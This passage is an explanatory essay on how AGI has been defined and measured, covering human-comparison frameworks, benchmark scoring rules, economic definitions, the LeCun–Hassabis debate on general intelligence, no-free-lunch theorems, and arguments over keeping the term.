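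The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single benchmark could cover all those skills, so replacing one that machines have mastered is consistent with the definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark so far as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so each failure was strong evidence that machines lacked something ordinary people had. The next replacement may be a bigger change, because ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few members of the public could invent something important or design a better AI in a 90-minute session, so a machine that failed such a test might still learn as efficiently as most people.

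## AGI as matching human abilities or human work

ARC Prize's definition of AGI compares machines with humans. Most companies and forecasters do the same, though they usually consider what a machine can do rather than how fast it learns. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so using them as the standard avoids having to define intelligence in the abstract. People can also check whether a system meets a human standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position* that a tester can show that a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can't be checked this way because nobody can compute it.

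### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems on a grid called Levels of AGI. The rows show how well a system performs compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
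|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At or somewhat above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

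Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, which made them Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term, and that OpenAI's charter describes something nearer to Exceptional. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already existed in 2023 also fits the grid, since they were describing level 1 (Emerging).

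The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most". Morris and colleagues expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people also have gaps in their abilities. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general.

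The percentiles are also more demanding than they look, because they refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, its Finnish is compared with that of Finnish speakers, and its bookkeeping with that of bookkeepers. An average bookkeeper who knows no Finnish would fail the Finnish test. If the list of tasks is long and specialised enough, no person is at the Competent level on most of it.

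### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes ten abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10 per cent, and reports scores for two OpenAI models. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to build the CHC model, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

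| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

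Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Tasks for this include recalling what someone discussed yesterday, or formatting a document to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which the researchers test with questions such as one about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. It scored zero on visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, and on a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer a rule from feedback.

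These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 is a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Other people can score newer models, because the definition describes tasks instead of listing fixed questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals this way.

Their well-educated adult is an idealised figure. A score of 100 per cent represents mastery of everything tested, and they say that "well-educated" does not mean having a college degree. Their sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would get at least one of those wrong.

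### Averages and weakest abilities

The rule for combining the ten scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage, while another scores 80 per cent on all ten. The first ranks higher if the scores are averaged, with 90 per cent against 80, but lower if each system is given the score of its weakest ability, with 0 against 80.

| System | Average | Minimum |
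|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |
| Forgetful system | 90% | 0% |
| Even system | 80% | 80% |

The forgetful system ranks higher under the average, while the even one ranks higher under the minimum rule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the forgetful case themselves and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

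GPT-5's score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74 per cent. If those three counted for only 5 per cent each and the other seven again shared the rest equally, it would score about 48 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and concede that other weights could be reasonable.

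Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a weak ability limits what the strong ones can achieve. One of his alternatives is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which gave GPT-5 a score of 16 per cent. A smaller number would have lowered that score. His preferred measure averages the results of many rules, from lenient to strict, and gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

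A strict minimum rule hides progress. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, but the rule gives both 0. It would also give a deaf professor a very low score because of the hearing tests. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which a system reaches a level when it passes a separate threshold for each family of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100 per cent, and a system can average 100 per cent only if it scores 100 per cent on everything. At that threshold, the average and the minimum rule always give the same answer about whether a system is AGI, so the choice between them affects only how far away AGI appears to be.

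### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a framework that has no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the eight.

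Researchers first test a system on many different tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, to produce a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

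Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems and give no results for real ones. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that exist are public, so models may have trained on the answers. In Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to build the missing tests in an online competition.

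Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people would have them too. If people's scores on the faculties followed a bell curve and each pair correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Matching the median on every faculty is therefore a higher standard than matching a typical person. It may still be the right standard for AGI, since an employer can give each task to someone who is good at it.

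### Doing people's jobs

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do rather than a list of abilities. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his requirement that AI programs be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The fraction of these jobs they could do would measure progress towards human-level AI.

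OpenAI's charter sets the threshold for AGI at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard notes that this requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and able to work without a person directing every step. One practical advantage of this definition is that most people have a clearer idea of a job than of a cognitive faculty. Another is that prices could determine how much each kind of work counts, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their own weights.

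But prices don't measure everything people mean by intelligence. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities that may have no well-defined economic value. They also object to any definition that requires a system to be in use. They would count a program's ability to do a doctor's work even if the law forbade it to practise. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow product such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

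The charter's threshold also moves when the economy changes. Suppose a small country spends $60 billion a year on paperwork and $40 billion on nursing care. An AI that outperforms people at all of the paperwork but none of the care outperforms them at 60 per cent of economically valuable work, so it counts as AGI. If the AI then cuts the cost of the same amount of paperwork to $6 billion, paperwork makes up only 13 per cent of the $46 billion now spent, and the same AI no longer qualifies. Paperwork's share would fall less if people bought more of it at the lower price.

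One could fix the threshold by using the jobs and prices of a particular year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the charter. Over time, though, the list of jobs would include more and more work that nobody pays for. Nilsson's test has a similar problem, because once machines have taken over a job completely, humans no longer ordinarily do it.

Recent scores on tests of realistic work are well below 100 per cent. Business Standard reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. Neither score shows what share of economically valuable work Astra can do, and finding out whether it outperforms people would require office workers' scores on the same tasks.

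Employers also need work to be reliable. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) cites a measurement in which the length of task an AI could complete alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent. The article also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave with little scrutiny and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Running the shop was a test closer to real work than any benchmark, but it is a single case, and many human owners also lose money when they start out.

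### Which people, and under what conditions

The definitions compare systems with different groups of people. A system that translates Portuguese contracts better than seven in ten professional translators would beat almost everyone in Burnell and colleagues' sample, because few adults can read Portuguese contracts. On Morris and colleagues' grid, it would be Competent at this task but not Expert. The charter requires a system to outperform "humans", so this one would pass if the word means typical translators but not if it means the best ones.

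Matching humanity as a whole would be a far higher standard than matching any individual. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject it because they want to measure human-level AI, not a machine with the combined knowledge and skills of every educated person. OpenAI's definition comes closer to this higher standard, since most economically valuable work includes thousands of specialised jobs, and no one can do more than a few.

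Tools make it harder to compare AI systems with people. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they want the human participants to have the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For example, to find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it makes sense to compare it with people driving modern cars that have safety aids.

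Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on one strength to hide a weakness, such as searching the web because its own recall is unreliable, or rereading a huge transcript because it cannot form lasting memories. They expect such methods to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. But their tests measure only whether a system can do the task, and a model with well-organised notes might tell its user what they discussed yesterday. It is unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues would give such a model credit. Morris and colleagues probably would, since their first principle is to judge what a system can accomplish rather than how it does it.

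Whether a system matches people can also depend on how much time it is allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their total score. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They agree, though, that a program that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would lower Sol's score much more than Astra's.

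Whether physical tasks count makes an even bigger difference. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the AI risk research institute MIRI, lists Nilsson's test alongside two that require a robot. One is to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the other is to enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree. Nilsson's wording covers plumbers as well as accountants, so a program without a body could not fully pass his test either.

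Most of the newer definitions leave out physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's motors and sensors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they dropped six physical, sensory or specialised domains from the version of the CHC model they started with. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI, though they accept that some knowledge of the world may be impossible to get without a body. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention the issue, but Morris and colleagues infer that the company did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. Burnell and colleagues, however, include control of a body or robot as one small part of generation.

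### Tests designed for people

A test that works well on people may measure something different in a machine. Ernest Davis, in a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, warns that human tests can give misleading results when used on AI, because the tests' designers wanted to distinguish between people or judge whether a person was fit for a particular task. For example, a law examination doesn't check whether candidates can remember a client's name the next day, since nearly all of them can. A machine could pass the examination without having that ability.

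Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing many simple abilities that examinations take for granted, including memory for yesterday's conversation. But a model's score can still mean something different from a person's. People who are good at remembering and rearranging lists also tend to be good at reasoning, which is one reason intelligence tests include such tasks. GPT-4, however, got full marks for working memory with text and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. A language model has the whole list available in its input, so the task may be less demanding for it than for a person.

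The CHC model's long record with people does not remove this difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the model, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the results and declare a pass. Whoever designs the AI test makes those decisions, and a century of research on humans doesn't support any particular choice. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before including them in an AGI benchmark.

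Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition does not depend on any one dataset. They usually treat success on existing questions as necessary but not sufficient, and advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones in case a company has trained its model on the originals. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tasks in several formats for the same reason. These precautions help to catch memorised answers, but they do not show that a machine's correct answers predict the same things as a person's would.

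A system that can do every task on a list has the abilities needed for those tasks, however it does them. But any list is a sample, and people who call a system AGI expect it to cope with tasks that nobody has tested, so its results on the list need to predict how it will do on other tasks. For that reason Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties and acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how each one relates to performance in the real world.

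## The view that no intelligence is general, and the no-free-lunch theorems

Definitions of AGI that use humans as the standard assume that humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said.

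Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy but are hard for machines, while chess feels hard but is easy to program, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. People rarely notice the tasks that are beyond them, so they mistake the range of tasks they can do for the full range of possible tasks.

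Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better. LeCun says people play worse because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

This shows that humans reach a low level at chess, but not that their abilities are narrow. Carlsen learned the game and could have learned many others. Tasks that people could hardly learn at all are better evidence for LeCun's view. If an object has 20 features, each either present or absent, there are about a million possible objects, and the number of ways to sort them into two classes has more than 315,000 digits. Almost all of these sortings follow no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising about a million arbitrary answers. People don't notice this limitation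 because they never need to learn such a sorting.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability, in theory, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He argued that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

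Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both arguments apply too widely. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's criterion hardly distinguishes a brain from a laptop. Learning also requires more than the ability to run any program, because the system must work out the right program from experience. LeCun's argument applies to every physical system. The word "general" doesn't ordinarily require covering a sizeable share of all possible problems. If it did, nothing would be general, and the word couldn't distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

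The two sides disagree less about what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things, and Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. He linked this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to support the stronger claim that no truly general learner is feasible.

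### What the theorems state

There are several no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered a learner that sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the labels of the rest. He proved that all learning algorithms have the same error rate on the remaining items when it is averaged over every possible way of labelling the items, with each given equal weight. This average is 50 per cent with two labels and 90 per cent with ten, the same as for random guessing.

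An example with three items shows why. Each item is labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. The learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third.

| First two labels | Labellings still possible |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 |

A learning rule assigns a guess of 0 or 1 to each of the four rows, so there are 16 rules. In every row, the third label is 0 in one of the remaining labellings and 1 in the other, so every rule is right in exactly one case per row, or four cases out of eight. The same proof works for more than three items, because each possible answer is equally common among the labellings that match what the learner has seen.

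The theorem depends on how one measures error. Wolpert (1995) had already noted that algorithms can differ under other measures, such as the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. If the truth is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, a learner that always guesses 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time, while one that always guesses 0 has an average squared error of 0.5.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm tries candidates one after another in the hope of finding a good one. There are finitely many candidates, and a function *f* gives each of them one of finitely many values. The algorithm picks each new candidate using only the candidates it has tried and their values. For any two algorithms A and B, and any number *m* of different candidates tried,

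Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B), summed over every possible function f

Here Φ is any measure of performance based on the values found, such as the best one so far, and E is its expected value. So if A beats B on some functions, B must outperform A by the same total amount across the others. Averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point would do no better by climbing than by walking downhill. The theorem doesn't account for running time or count repeat visits to the same candidate.

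The theorems have a surprising consequence for cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A researcher sets part of the data aside, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the algorithm that makes the most errors. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that each procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the two do equally well on average over all possible problems. He doubts that any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method.

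### When some problems are more likely than others

The averages are equal because every labelling has the same weight. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six labellings have 1/12 each. After two matching labels, the probability that the third also matches is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4, so a learner that predicts a match is right 75 per cent of the time.

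| Guess after two matching labels | All labellings equally likely | Matching labels more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The same label again | 50% | 75% |
| The opposite label | 50% | 25% |
| Always 0 | 50% | 50% |

The copying rule does better in the second column because its inductive bias, the assumption that labels tend to match, is true there. Any algorithm's expected performance is its average performance over all problems, weighted by the probability of each problem. Wolpert describes this as how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it faces.

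Even when the probabilities are uneven, experience can help a learner only if the cases it has seen are related to those it hasn't. If the first label were almost always 0 and the other two were each decided by a separate fair coin toss, some labellings would be much more likely than others, but the first two labels would still give no clue to the third.

Giving all problems equal weight removes any relation between what has been observed and what comes next. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of people who have called the sky blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Averaging over all possible problems in this way assumes that experience is useless, so it is not a neutral starting point.

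Wolpert replies that he never claimed all problems are equally likely in the real world. He uses equal weights as a mathematical tool, and argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm must assume something about the problems it will face. He also argued in 1996 that equal weights are the average case, because as many uneven weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this only repeats the problem at a higher level, since it gives all the weightings equal weight without a reason. They think the burden is on Wolpert to justify his weights, not on his critics to show that some algorithms are generally better. Wolpert is still right that no learner can do without assumptions, as the example of the three labels shows.

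### A bias towards simplicity

Learners might still share one useful assumption, that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Lattimore and Hutter weight each labelling by the programs that produce it, with short programs counting for more, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. They prove that some algorithm then has an average error below 50 per cent, if there are enough items and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the labels.

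Their proof in effect uses the copying rule. If every label so far is 1, the algorithm guesses 1, and in all other cases it does at least as well as chance. "Always 1" is such a simple pattern that its weight stays above a fixed minimum however many items there are, while the weights of the remaining alternatives shrink towards zero. This gives the algorithm a small advantage, but Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it doesn't guarantee an advantage of any useful size.

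Lattimore and Hutter get a stronger result for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen, if the examples are varied enough. Suppose the items are the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and each item's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight items sees eight 0s, concludes that every label is 0, and gets all the others wrong. Eight items chosen at random would probably reveal the rule. No computer can carry out this method exactly, because finding the simplest rule requires Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Wolpert adds that Lattimore and Hutter haven't refuted his theorem, since they just assume that simpler problems are more likely.

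Whether that assumption is true of the world is partly an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) found that trained neural networks could compress the labels in many real datasets to far below their original size. Random labels can almost never be compressed that much, so the real labels are highly structured.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. In one experiment they generated number sequences from formulas. For example, multiplying each position *i* (starting from 0) by *i* + 2 gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from text, so they also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random parameters. These copies generated sequences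 of ten symbols, and repetitive ones such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 came up far more often than they would by chance.

Another experiment tested whether this preference carries over between unrelated fields. Convolutional networks are built for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted the labels well, and the researchers attribute almost all of this success to a preference for simple rules.

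People tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than the world as a whole. This matters less for general intelligence, since people mostly want machines to solve the kinds of problem they collect data about. The networks' bias also doesn't help with every simple problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at some that have a recursive structure, in which a pattern contains smaller copies of itself.

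### Why no learner is best at everything

Some no-free-lunch results involve no averaging, so nobody can avoid them by changing the weights. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and try to predict the next digit. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

For any learner that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong, because each digit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. If the learner is a computer program, this sequence is computable, and another program can predict it perfectly by running the learner and reversing its predictions.

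One can build a strictly better learner, which predicts the troublesome sequence as long as the digits match it and copies the first learner after any mismatch. It succeeds wherever the first one did, and also on the troublesome sequence. But another sequence, built the same way, defeats the improved learner, and so on without end. Belot calls such results "better-but-no-best". They conflict with the popular summary of Wolpert's theorem, that all learners are equally good, because one learner can beat another on some sequences without losing to it on any others.

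Belot also proves that the sequences any learner can learn could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while those it fails on are too numerous to list this way. Most infinite sequences cannot be produced by any program, so this result is less damaging to learning than it sounds. Belot finds that failure still dominates among computable sequences, but he needs a more technical notion of size to show it.

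Together these results rule out a learner that is best at everything, or that succeeds wherever any learner could. A learner can still be good across the problems our world presents, as long as those problems share some structure and the learner has a bias that suits it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. But the theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure favours simple environments. A better objection is that no computer can run AIXI, the agent that scores highest on the measure.

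Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest another way a method can be general. They distinguish algorithms that take only data from those that also take a model, a set of candidate rules the user considers plausible. Cross-validation is of the second kind. Its user can give it different candidates for medicine and for astronomy, and learning theory can then show that it does well compared with the best candidate available. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that this justification is always relative to the model, and that no model has an absolute justification. But an autonomous machine would have to choose its own models, and once its method of choosing them is fixed, the whole system is again a learner with its own bias.

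### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The system doesn't need to have all the skills at once, which they think makes the goal feasible. They expect SAI to require several specialised models working together rather than a single architecture.

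The proposal is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, as they acknowledge. Unlike him, they refuse to call such an intelligence general and reject human performance as the benchmark. They leave open what makes a task useful, and consider this question largely separate from their argument. But, as with Chollet's measure, somebody has to choose the tasks before anyone can measure how fast a system learns them.

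The measure also doesn't quite match the definition. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day but never becomes better than an average bookkeeper, while another takes a month and ends up better than anyone. The first adapts faster, but only the second meets the requirement to exceed humans. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but their goal of a system that could learn to surpass people at everything they do is general in the sense most people have in mind, and broader than most definitions of AGI require.

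### Specialists and generalists in practice

They expect specialists to outperform generalists because resources are finite. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This argument assumes that the tasks have little work in common. Suppose ten tasks all need the same 40 hours of groundwork, and each needs another 10 hours of its own. A specialist in one task needs 50 hours, and ten separate specialists need 500, but a generalist can learn all ten in 140. The specialist is better at its task if each system has only 50 hours, but with 140 hours the generalist is just as good at that task and can do nine others.

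Training a network on several tasks also sometimes makes it worse at each, because the tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters. This effect is called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models avoid it by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. They treat such models as evidence for specialisation, which is a fair description of the models' internal structure. But users interact with such a model as one system that does many things, and most definitions of AGI judge it that way.

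Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes in 2021. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show how a general model would have done with the same data and computing power.

Experience elsewhere in machine learning favours broader methods. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used separate hand-designed methods for images and text, and now use transformers for both. This shows that a field doesn't necessarily need its own kind of learner, though sharing a type of network is not the same as having a single trained model that does everything. Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small image-recognition network, which did better on small datasets, with a larger one that did better on a big dataset. With a built-in preference for the smaller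 network, the combination matched whichever network did better on each dataset.

The ARC puzzles allow a rough comparison between a specialist model and a general-purpose one, both from 2026. Cognizant's tiny model, trained only on ARC data, scored just over 20 percentage points below Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and more than 70 points below it on ARC-AGI-2. The two took the tests under different conditions, and Opus 5 had probably seen a good deal of ARC material too. The specialist did remarkably well for its size, but it fell much further behind on the harder puzzles, even though the format was the same.

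A general system can also build specialized systems when it needs them, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote search programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each program could be as narrow as a chess engine without making Astra less general.

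## Whether to keep or drop the term AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence because they think no intelligence is general. Most other critics of the term object instead to how researchers and companies use it, and some would object even if everyone agreed that humans have general intelligence.

### A shared word without a shared goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" gives researchers an illusion of consensus. Suppose one member of a funding committee wants a cheap automated office worker, and another wants to understand how minds learn. Both may vote for "AGI research" without noticing that they want different things, so the committee never discusses which goal deserves the money.

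The word "general" causes similar trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings it has in machine learning, such as performing many different tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A team can put off deciding what its system is for by calling it general. The researchers call this "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. An earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), criticised definitions of AGI that present value judgments about which abilities matter as purely technical choices.

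In September 2026, Brockman and Huang both declared AGI without saying what they meant by it, which supports the claim that the word hides disagreement. Better definitions might still solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues openly set out the disagreements, and that others might also keep AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps. They answer that people like AGI because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

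But they accept that privacy and fairness are contested too, and researchers still do useful work on both. They suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as open to dispute as AGI. Their argument gives a laboratory good reason to specify what it is trying to build, but less reason to drop the term once it has done so.

### The gap between AI research and cognitive science

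The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), writing in *Science*, argues that AI researchers and cognitive scientists have very different ideas of intelligence. AI researchers often picture a single agent maximising a reward, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. On that view, it makes sense to imagine increasing a machine's intelligence until it surpasses people at everything. Most cognitive scientists would instead describe human intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular way of life. They have evidence that it depends on having a body, having emotions and living among other people. A person's goals also develop from needs and culture, whereas an imagined AGI often pursues one fixed goal.

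Mitchell doubts the intuitions behind many predictions about AGI, but she doesn't ask people to stop using the term. She points out that such intuitions have failed before. Some scholars had expected that a machine would need human-level general intelligence to win at chess or translate between languages.

Bowen Xu, a doctoral student working on AGI, replied in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”* (2024) that "general" has a reasonably clear meaning, since it sets AGI apart from narrow AI. He added that many AGI researchers already expect a system to learn several goals from experience, some of which may conflict, and that they leave out biological details because they want a concept that covers animals, groups and machines as well as people.

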